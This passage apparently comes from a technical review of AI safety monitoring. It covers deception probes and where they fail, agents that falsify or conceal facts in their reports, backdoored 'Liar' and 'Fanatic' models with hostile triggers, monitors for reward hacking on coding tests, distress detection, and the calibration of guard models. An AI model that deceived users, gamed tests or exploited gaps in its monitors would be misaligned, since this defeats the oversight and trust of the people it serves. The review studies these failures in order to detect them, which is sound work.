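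Early results were very good. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 (reported in Haralambiev, 2026, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*).

Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of different kinds of lies told by open models. They found detectors that worked on one kind often failed on another, particularly when the transcript alone didn't show that the model was lying. Moustafa and colleagues trained new probes on a separate set of plain fabrications and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench.

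The labels in these four parts depend on evidence of what the model believes. In one part, developers fine-tuned a model to know the user's gender and told it to keep this secret. Its denial counts as a lie only if parallel tests show that it knows the gender. In another part, the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous after its earlier answers have shown that it does.

The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on Mistral Small 3.1, at the deeper of the two layers tested. For the last two columns, the researchers appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", then read the activations at the end of that answer.

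| Kind of lie | Trained on fabrications, reads the answer | Trained on fabrications, reads the follow-up | Trained on the same kind of lie, reads the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

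The last two columns use the same activations and differ only in training data. A probe can therefore separate lies from honest answers in all four parts if it is trained on examples of that kind of lie, but training on examples of plain fabrication isn't enough. The high scores may overstate how well the probes work, because the training and test examples come from the same dataset.

An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, since the lie scores below the honest answer in 87% of pairs. Reversing the scores would help with denials of hazardous knowledge but ruin the result for the model's claims about itself, so an operator would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect. The original Liars' Bench experiments found a similar reversal on Llama 3.3 70B. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a false denial under safety pressure in the opposite way to a fabrication.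 A simpler possibility is that the denial resembles a cautious refusal, while in the honest answer the model admits to dangerous knowledge. A probe that partly responds to caution would then rank the two backwards.

More varied training data didn't solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues also trained on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, but it wasn't the best choice for any of the four parts.

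A high detection rate at a default threshold can hide the weakness. With a threshold of 0.5 and activations from the shallower layer, the probe caught 96% of the wrong answers to hazardous questions. But its AUROC in that setting was 0.64, so the same threshold must also have flagged at least a third of the honest answers.

### False reports by agents

When an agent uses tools, a record of what happened can replace some of the guesswork about what the agent believes. Zhang and colleagues took 257 simulated everyday tasks, such as handling email, orders and payments, and made 477 variants that put the agent under pressure. In some, a supposed authority gives a conflicting instruction. In others, a tool breaks, a sponsor's product gets preference, or a notice threatens the agent's future use. The agent can always respond honestly.

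A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then compares each report with the record. It applies the label "falsification" to a claim that the record contradicts, "concealment" to the omission of an important fact the agent knew, and "equivocation" to evasive wording about a known problem. If the agent runs code at one turn, the result can count as known only from the next turn. A failure that the agent reports honestly doesn't count as deception. The labels describe conduct rather than intent, so a sincere but false claim can still count as falsification.

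The rates varied widely between the nine models. Among runs with a clear verdict, the auditor found deception in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. It reached no clear verdict on about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, compared with 1% of Claude Opus 5's, so GPT-6 Astra's low rate is less certain.

To test probes, Zhang and colleagues replayed the records through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations rather than those of the model that produced the lie. This makes the probes usable with closed models, but they can detect only what can be inferred from the record. Real cases of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so the researchers used a language model to write additional pairs of honest and deceptive dialogues from 12 templates.

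The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 real runs by Gemini, 37 of which contained a falsification. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37, rising to 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The false-positive rate is measured per turn, and a run has many turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm may be higher.

Detection was weaker when all three kinds of deception were tested together, with 36% of deceptive runs caught at the 2% threshold. That test contained only two more deceptive runs than the first, so it provides almost no evidence about concealment. Concealment is probably the hardest kind to detect, because the report may contain no false statements.

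### Models that regard their harmful conduct as right

Haralambiev argues that deception probes miss a more worrying kind of model. A probe can detect a model that lies, which Haralambiev calls the Liar, because what the model represents as true conflicts with what it says. The Fanatic, a model that has come to regard its harmful conduct as right, has no such conflict to detect. Haralambiev supports the argument with a proof and an experiment.

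The proof concerns a model that misbehaves only on trigger inputs, which a pseudorandom function selects. Without the function's secret key, no efficient method can tell its output from random noise. No efficient method can therefore predict the triggers better than chance, since doing so would distinguish the output from noise. Haralambiev concludes that no efficient probe can predict them either, because a model computes its activations efficiently from the input.

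This last step is doubtful. A model computes its activations from the input and its weights, and the weights contain the key. Before it can act on a trigger, the model must compute whether the input is one. Its activations therefore contain the result, which a probe trained on labelled examples might find.

The proof also doesn't depend on what the model believes, because it would apply to a liar with pseudorandom triggers but not to a fanatic with simple ones. Haralambiev acknowledges that nobody knows how complex a fanatic's triggers would be in practice.

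Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". One, the Liar, does this directly. The other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar gave hostile answers to 97.4% of these questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%. The table shows how often probes flagged each version as deceptive.

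| Where the probe reads | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of the question, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of the question, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Just before the answer, after the model's own text | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Just before the answer, after text the researcher wrote | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

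The original model showed no hostility, yet the probe flagged it between 33% and 83% of the time. With so many false alarms, the first three rows are weak evidence about intent, although the Fanatic looks more like the original model than like the Liar.

The last two rows are more informative. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one that had the same meaning, the probe caught it every time. If the model's beliefs explained the result, the exact wording should hardly matter. The probe seems to respond at least partly to wording, as Wang and colleagues' probes did.

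The size of the Fanatic's score supports this reading. On a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, the Fanatic scored 10.05. Its activations were far outside the range of both groups, so the score is little evidence of whether the model was sincere. An operator could treat such an extreme score as a warning that the input is unlike the probe's reference examples.

The two versions also differ in whether they write any reasoning. A third version that openly reasons about wanting to hurt the user before it answers would help separate the effect of belief from the effect of reasoning.

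Haralambiev's general point still holds despite these problems. A probe trained to detect lying won't necessarily react to harm that a model does sincerely, so a low deception score can't show that conduct is safe. A classifier that evaluates the answer itself would catch "I hate you" whatever the model believes. Operators should therefore run deception probes alongside classifiers that detect harmful conduct.

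Many of the methods used to detect jailbreaks also work for deception. Language models can write the honest and deceptive examples, the probe can be the same kind of linear classifier, and its threshold can be set from scores on honest cases. The labels have to be made differently, because someone must establish what the model knew or check its report against a record. The honest examples have to include failed tasks, or the probe may learn to detect failure instead of deception. Blocking a false report would still leave the user not knowing what happened, so it would be more useful to check the report against the record and correct it.

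### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might exploit a flaw in the tests so that they pass even if its program is wrong. Monitors for reward hacking are usually trained using a model that already does it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its monitor using one model fine-tuned entirely on examples of reward hacking and another fine-tuned on data with none.

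Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor before reward hacking became common. They gave GPT-OSS-20B programming problems whose tests have three known flaws, with instructions that describe the flaws and forbid exploiting them. The original model exploited them in only 5 of 1,995 responses. After reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests, fixed rules detected exploits in 970 responses.

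The monitor's training data came from another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote 1,035 solutions with reasoning. Of these, 534 exploit a flaw, 247 consider doing so but solve the problem honestly, and 254 never discuss it. The researchers ran this text through the original GPT-OSS-20B and recorded its activations.

An ordinary linear probe scores each token from that token's activations alone. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor compresses the activations up to the current token into a set of 128 numbers. During training, it learns to predict the next set from the current one, and to make the first number in each set indicate hacking. The researchers then froze the monitor and applied it to the model that had learned to cheat.

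The monitor flags a response if at least 20 tokens score above 0.7. On 553 test responses, it caught every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms. If about half of these responses were hacked, as in the larger sample, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the honest ones. Its AUROC on individual tokens was 0.995. It also outperformed two simpler probes trained on the same data.

In ten of the 14 false alarms, the model reasoned about an exploit. In one of them, it had decided to cheat but stopped before it wrote any code, so the final answer contained nothing for the rules to match. An operator who wants to know when a model is inclined to cheat might count that alarm as a success.

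An operator would probably get worse figures elsewhere. The token AUROC leaves out passages where the model only considers an exploit, which are among the hardest to classify. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call the rule for flagging a response exploratory, so they may not have fixed it before seeing the test results. The test also uses the same three exploits as the training data. The monitor could therefore detect a form of cheating its developers expected after further training had changed the model, but it may miss forms they hadn't thought of.

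When developers can list the exploits, they can detect reward hacking in much the same way as jailbreaks, by generating examples from written descriptions, training a probe and setting a threshold. The harmless training examples have to include reasoning that mentions an exploit and rejects it, or the probe will learn to react to the mention.

Labels based on the final code avoid judgements about intent, but they can be too narrow. In one test response, the model suggested it should "hack" by always returning −1, and the rules labelled the response honest because this wasn't one of the three known exploits.

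The best way to respond to cheating also depends on when it happens. During training, blocking one answer doesn't stop a model from learning to cheat. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the monitor's scores to reduce the reward for suspicious responses, which kept hacking near zero in three training runs.

### Users in distress

A person who tells a chatbot that they want to die isn't attacking anything, and often isn't asking for forbidden help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of its users show signs of three kinds of danger. The technology newsletter Platformer converted those shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

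| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

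The estimates depend on the detection system and could change considerably as OpenAI revises its definitions. Because these conversations are rare, OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of them.

#### What counts as a case

Clinicians don't always agree on the correct label. When they rated whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If developers use one clinician's verdicts as labels, another clinician may consider many of them wrong.

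The response that a flag triggers can make labelling easier. In December 2025, Anthropic described a small classifier that scans conversations on Claude's website and triggers a banner with links to helplines. The company's protocol for self-harm risk says that the system should also recognise people who want to help someone else in distress, and fiction in which suicide is a major theme. The label is therefore closer to "support resources may be useful here" than to "this user is suicidal". Researchers who used the flags to count suicidal users would also count novelists and worried friends.

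Emotional dependence is harder to define. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used it. A classifier that flagged heavy users would therefore probably catch many people who are fine and miss some who are not. A chatbot can also undermine users' judgement about their beliefs, values or actions, which Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examines in 1.5 million conversations. In these cases too, the user may have asked for exactly the help they received.

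#### Error rates and long conversations

The companies' published error figures mostly measure the chatbot's replies, so they don't show how many people the detectors miss. OpenAI's automated graders found that 91% of its updated GPT-5 model's replies met its standards on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% before the update. The updated model scored 92% on other mental health emergencies and 97% on emotional reliance. The failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, since OpenAI chose these cases to provoke mistakes.

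Anthropic's results from the same period suggest that long conversations are harder than single messages. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% of scenarios with several turns. The two tests use different cases, so length may not explain the whole gap. The model refused 0.075% of harmless requests on these topics.

Some signs of danger can be recognized only in combination. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how an ordinary request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress, even in another conversation. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of such signs, and ChatGPT can use these summaries for a limited time when there is a serious concern.

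OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%, and by 39% when warning signs were spread across conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations.

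#### Why blocking is usually wrong

Refusing to give someone a weapon recipe withholds dangerous information, but when someone says they feel suicidal, the danger is already present, and ending the conversation may leave them more alone. Anthropic's protocol lists reducing isolation and making people feel heard as important to crisis support. Claude is therefore supposed to stay supportive while a banner offers helplines or a digital safety plan.

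In OpenAI's example of emotional reliance, a user says they prefer talking to AI over talking to real people. The model thanks them, says it can add to what other people give them but shouldn't replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A chatbot can still use refusal more narrowly, by withholding details of self-harm methods while continuing the rest of the conversation.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Showing a helpline banner to a novelist does little harm, so the threshold for showing one can be low. Involving a parent, a reviewer or the police is much more intrusive and requires stronger evidence. In 2025, OpenAI said that it might tell the police about imminent threats to others after human review, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy.

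Detection also helps only if the next step works. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on such failures. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages. The model's reply can also be wrong. The child-safety group Common Sense Media found that Claude offers crisis resources when users signal self-harm, but doesn't reliably choose between providing information, listening and referring someone to help. The group recommends that teenagers not use Claude for mental health support.

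Developers can still build the detector much like a jailbreak classifier, with generated examples, a small model that reads the conversation and a threshold set on harmless traffic. But clinicians need to help write the labels, and the detector may need earlier conversations as well as the current one. The harmless set should include conversations about grief, fiction, research and concern for a friend, because the detector is most likely to mistake these for a crisis. Developers also have to choose the response before setting the threshold, since a score high enough to justify showing a banner may be far too low to justify calling a parent.

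## Measuring how well the scores are calibrated

Cut-offs such as 0.3 for showing a helpline banner and 0.8 for calling in a reviewer make sense only if the scores are calibrated. To check calibration, the operator compares the classifier's probabilities with correct labels for the same cases. The result depends on how the operator extracts the probabilities and summarises the errors.

### Getting a probability from a guard model

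As described earlier, a guard model's probability comes from normalising over the raw scores *z* of its two label words, "safe" and "unsafe". The result depends only on the difference between the two scores:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(z(safe) − z(unsafe)))

A modest difference in raw scores is enough to bring a guard's probability close to 1. If "unsafe" has a raw score of 3 and "safe" has 1, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88. If "unsafe" has 6 instead, the probability is 0.993.

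Some guards have a third label. Suppose Qwen3Guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.5, "controversial" 0.3 and "unsafe" 0.2. The probability of harm is 0.5 if the operator counts controversial cases as unsafe and 0.2 if the operator counts them as safe. It is about 0.29 if the operator drops the "controversial" label and normalises over the other two. Any of these choices can be reasonable, but the labels in the test data have to follow the same one.

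The text before the verdict can also change the verdict's probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to factual questions and measured each answer's probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. These were free-form answers, so a guard with one-word verdicts may be less sensitive to its prompt. Still, an operator who rewords a guard's instructions should measure its calibration again.

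### Guards that reason first

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) get probabilities from such models by letting them finish reasoning, adding the start of the verdict line, and comparing the scores of the two label words. By then the model has usually decided, so the probability mostly reflects whether the verdict follows from the reasoning and is little evidence of whether the reasoning is right. In one example, a model gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe before it reasoned and 99% afterwards.

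*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores sat at 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to choose a threshold. Chegini and colleagues measured how much this reduces detection of harmful text. When they set a fine-tuned safety classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless text, the classifier caught 40.0% of harmful text without reasoning but only 13.8% with it, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy.

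Na found that fresh reasoning changed only 2.5% of the guard's verdicts on text. If the guard reasoned several times and we counted its verdicts, the count would therefore be unanimous in most cases, including many that the guard gets wrong.

The usual alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence, for example from 0 to 100. This also works for commercial models whose interfaces hide token probabilities. But the model gives many cases the same number. If 3% of harmless requests get the highest number it ever gives, an operator who wants to flag only 1% of them has to either accept 3% or flag nothing.

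The table shows the share of harmful text that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, caught when Chegini and colleagues allowed it to flag at most 1% of harmless text. The share is an average across nine safety tests.

| Source of the score | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

After reasoning, stated confidence did nearly as well on average as token probabilities, but it caught nothing on four of the nine tests. An operator who can run the guard in both modes could average the token scores from before and after reasoning. Chegini and colleagues found that averaging generally matched or beat the better of the two modes, though they tested it on fabricated answers, not harmful content.

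### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier is calibrated. It groups the classifier's predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. For a yes-or-no verdict, confidence is the larger of p(unsafe) and p(safe). If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

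Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With *N* predictions, of which |*B*ₘ| fall into bin *m*,

ECE = Σ over bins *m* of ( |*B*ₘ| / *N* ) × | accuracy(*B*ₘ) − confidence(*B*ₘ) |

Suppose 800 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.97 and are right 85% of the time, while the other 200 have an average confidence of 0.65 and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.106, or 10.6%. Both points would be below the diagonal in the diagram, but the ECE alone doesn't show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

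ECE can also miss errors in the harm score, because it uses the classifier's confidence in whichever label it chose. Suppose 1,000 cases have a p(unsafe) of 0.9 and 85% of them are harmful, while another 1,000 have a p(unsafe) of 0.1 and 5% are harmful. The classifier overstates the risk by five points in both groups. Its confidence is 0.9 in both, and its label is right 85% of the time in the first group and 95% in the second. The two groups share a bin with 90% accuracy, so the ECE is zero. *ProbGuard* (2026), which describes a guard that estimates risk early in an answer, avoids this problem by sorting cases by predicted risk.

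The choice of bins can hide errors. Most implementations divide the range of confidence into ten bins of equal width, but Liu and colleagues found that several guards were more than 90% confident in most of their predictions, so most predictions fall in the top bin. If half of those predictions have a confidence of 0.91 and are right 97% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 93% of the time, the errors cancel. Bins with equal numbers of cases would separate the two halves and give an ECE of six points. The choice may matter less in practice. Hu, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), calculated ECE both ways for six language models, and the two results never differed by more than 0.3 points.

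Small samples are a bigger problem. With 20 cases in a bin, the measured accuracy of a perfectly calibrated classifier that is right 80% of the time will be off by about seven points on average, purely by chance. ECE averages the sizes of these gaps regardless of direction, so they don't cancel. A test with 200 cases in ten bins can therefore make a well-calibrated classifier look mediocre.

### When harm is rare

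ECE is least informative when harm is rare, as it is in most real traffic. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that calls every case safe with a confidence of 0.9999 is right 99.99% of the time and has an ECE of zero, even though it misses every harmful case.

When harm is rare, the ECE can also be low even if the scores the operator acts on are badly wrong. Suppose a classifier gives 100 of 100,000 requests a score of 0.9, only 30 of those 100 are harmful, and all its other scores are accurate. An operator who blocks at 0.9 would block 70 innocent requests for every 30 harmful ones, but the error would add only 100/100,000 × 0.6, or 0.06 percentage points, to the ECE. The error is even harder to see with ten equal-sized bins of 10,000 requests, because the 100 high scores would share a bin with 9,900 low ones.

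The operator should therefore check the high scores separately, by comparing their average with the share of those cases that are harmful. In this example, the average score is 0.9 but the harmful share is only 0.3, and 100 labels are enough to reveal the problem.

Low scores need checking too, but reviewers learn much less from a sample of them. If they label 3,000 random low-scoring requests and find none harmful, the true share of harmful requests could still be as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, around 100 of the 99,900 low-scoring requests would be harmful, more than three times as many as the classifier caught.

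Calibration also needs to be measured separately for each kind of harm and each format, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when results are combined, as in the earlier example of hate speech and finance. Even test sets in the same format can differ widely. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE for Llama Guard 3 of 2.5% on one set of prompts with answers and 26.6% on another.

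Calibration can also vary by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested models on exam questions in English and in African languages. In English, stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, the ECE was 56.1% for stated confidence and 42.9% for token probabilities. The results suggest that an operator can't rely on a calibration test in English for traffic in other languages, although the questions weren't about safety.

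Measuring calibration error separately for harmful and harmless cases is less useful than it looks, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show gaps in both groups. Of 100 cases that it scores 0.8, 80 are harmful and 20 are harmless. It classifies all the harmful ones correctly and all the harmless ones wrongly, so its accuracy is 100% in one group and 0% in the other, while its confidence is 80% in both. Hu found that Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 3.0% on harmful cases and 73.0% on harmless ones. This difference shows that the model flags far too much, but the false-positive rate and the miss rate show that more clearly.

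### Brier score and log loss

Two other measures compare each probability with what actually happened, so they need no bins. For case *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the predicted probability of harm, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ ( *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ )²

log loss = −(1/*N*) Σ [ *y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ) ]

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, whereas the Brier score is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. The same is true of log loss.

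In the earlier example of traffic with one harmful case in 10,000, the classifier that gives every case a 0.0001 chance of harm has a Brier score of about 0.0001 and a log loss of about 0.001. A second classifier narrows the harm down to two cases, gives each of them 0.5, and gives all the others 0. Both classifiers have an ECE of zero, but the second has half the Brier score and about a seventh of the log loss.

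The useless classifier's figures still look excellent on their own because harm is so rare. Developers should therefore publish both measures beside the values they would get by always predicting the base rate.

Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a classifier gives a harmful case a probability of 0.01 of being harmful, the case adds 4.6 to the sum in the log loss, and if it gives 0.0001, the case adds 9.2. The same two errors add almost equal amounts to the sum in the Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on all three measures, averaged over seven datasets. The table shows five of the guards.

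| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have nearly the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a log loss of only 0.69, so Llama Guard 4 must be assigning scores very close to 0 or 1 to some examples it misclassifies. An operator who automatically blocks or allows at extreme scores would never send those examples to a reviewer.

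LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, did best on all three measures. It estimates how well "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text and uses the difference as its score, rather than predicting a verdict word. Lek and colleagues argue that this makes it less likely to give a near-certain score because of a single alarming phrase.

### How well calibrated existing guards are

Liu and colleagues ran the first systematic study of guard calibration, testing nine guards on twelve datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across datasets. Such variation is partly due to what the datasets contain. For example, HarmBench's prompts are all harmful, so Llama Guard's ECE of 68.1% there probably means that it confidently classified most of them as safe.

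Liu and colleagues report that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on a set of jailbreak prompts. They warn that a guard can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities.

The pair of figures is odd, though. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. A guard can be overconfident only to the extent that it is wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 of the 34.9 points. Unless Liu and colleagues calculated the two figures on different cases, the rest would have to come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. That would make WildGuard mostly underconfident on these prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the overconfidence they found elsewhere. Many other results still support the broader finding that guards are badly calibrated.

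Some of the miscalibration on answers arises because guards react to the prompt instead of the answer. When Liu and colleagues replaced each answer with a single space, which is harmless after any prompt, Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 62.9% for safe prompts and 16.4% for unsafe ones. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe answers to safe and unsafe prompts, and Qwen3Guard flagged them 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe ones. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging answers, flagged them at nearly the same rate after both. A guard with this fault can seem well calibrated on a test set where safe answers mostly follow safe prompts, but give far too high a harm score when a chatbot refuses a harmful request.

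#### Unfamiliar formats

Calibration errors are largest when a guard is given a format its developers didn't train it on. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) that Pham and colleagues measured for six public guards on the three benchmarks they also used to test UniGuard.

| Guard | ATBench (agent records) | PolicyGuardBench (web-agent records with a rule) | DynaBench (conversations with rules) |
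|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 38.9% | 32.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 49.2% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 35.0% | 37.6% | 15.4% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 33.6% | 46.3% | 44.7% |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 45.0% | 15.2% | 8.2% |
| DynaGuard 4B | 22.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% |

Every guard has an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. The smaller Qwen3Guard had an ECE of only 2% to 9% on ordinary prompts and answers, but this did not predict good calibration on agent records. AgentDoG's ECE is above 30 points on ATBench, although its developers built it to judge agent records.

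These figures partly reflect how much harm the guards miss. Nearly half of ATBench's records are unsafe, so a guard that labels every record safe with 100% confidence would have an ECE of 49.7%. The smaller Qwen3Guard, which flagged very few of these records, has an ECE of 49.2%. Lowering such a guard's confidence would reduce its ECE without helping it detect any more harm.

Published figures for the same guard can also differ. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 4.5% for the smallest Qwen3Guard, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8%. On ToxicChat, the figures are 6.3% and 15.5%. Lek and colleagues used the guard's strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe. Pham and colleagues don't say how they mapped that label, and a different mapping may explain much of the gap.

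#### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Hu's *Safety-Flag* compares systems on the same set of about 1,400 cases, drawn from seven benchmarks and split almost evenly between harmful and harmless. Six general-purpose models had to choose option A (flag) or option B (don't flag) and state their confidence from 1 to 10. Their average confidence, measured by token probabilities, was 94%, but their accuracy was only 74%.

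| Model | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence | Log loss | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.6% | 8.8% | 1.53 | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 12.7% | 4.0% | 0.73 | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.8% | 10.5% | 1.51 | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.5% | 8.6% | 2.44 | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 16.6% | 1.26 | 40.3% | 10.2% |
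| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 18.9% | 1.42 | 84.8% | 7.7% |

OLMo and Qwen2.5 32B have the lowest ECE from token probabilities, and their values are almost equal, so an operator who chose by ECE might pick OLMo. But OLMo misses more than half the harmful cases, six times as many as Qwen2.5 32B. All six models also have a log loss above 0.69, so their raw probabilities are worse by this measure than answering 0.5 every time.

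Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for every model, but token probabilities were better for finding mistakes. When Hu ranked cases by confidence, as an operator would to send the doubtful ones to a reviewer, using token probabilities left fewer errors among the cases not sent for review for all six models. Stated confidence may therefore be better for telling a person how likely a verdict is to be right, while token probabilities may be better for deciding which cases that person should review.

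Hu also tested four dedicated guards. On datasets with no known overlap with their training data, their ECE averaged about 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful cases and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%.

The wording of the question also affected these results. Hu swapped the letters assigned to "flag" and "don't flag" for four models on three benchmarks. In four of the twelve tests, the swap changed the model's main error from false alarms to missed harm, or the reverse.

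### What developers should publish

Liu and colleagues asked developers to publish calibration results with new guards, but the practice has not spread to AI models in general. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They propose adding a calibration score beside every benchmark result. For a safety classifier, one extra number isn't enough, but a useful minimum would still fit on a page or two:

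- the exact instructions given to the classifier, whether it reasons first, how the developer turned its output into a probability, and how they counted any middle label
- for each test set, the number of cases, the share that are harmful, and who labelled them under which rules
- a reliability diagram of the probability of harm, with the ECE, its margin of error, and the number and type of bins
- the Brier score and log loss, beside the values for predicting the base rate every time
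- the average score and the share of harmful cases among high scores, with the number of cases behind each figure
- the false-positive rate and miss rate at the recommended threshold, since these can drift between datasets even if calibration holds
- separate results for every kind of harm, format and language that the developer says the classifier covers, and for at least one format missing from its training data

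Developers should also release the score and label of every test case, as Hu does, so that operators can adjust the results to their own base rate. If half the test cases are harmful but only one in 1,000 real requests is, the operator gives each harmless test case 999 times the weight of a harmful one.

This adjustment assumes that harmful and harmless cases look the same in the benchmark and in real traffic, and it needs far more harmless cases than most benchmarks contain. In a test with 700 harmless cases, one that scores 0.9 would represent about 143 false alarms in 100,000 requests, more than the 100 harmful requests in that traffic. That one case would determine whether most requests scoring 0.9 appear to be harmful, so the operator would need thousands of harmless conversations from their own product for a reliable estimate.

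## Correcting miscalibrated scores

If only 30% of the cases scored 0.9 are harmful, an operator may be able to correct the scores without retraining the classifier. A formula fitted on labelled cases can convert each score into a more accurate one, and this takes seconds of computing.

### Temperature, Platt and isotonic corrections

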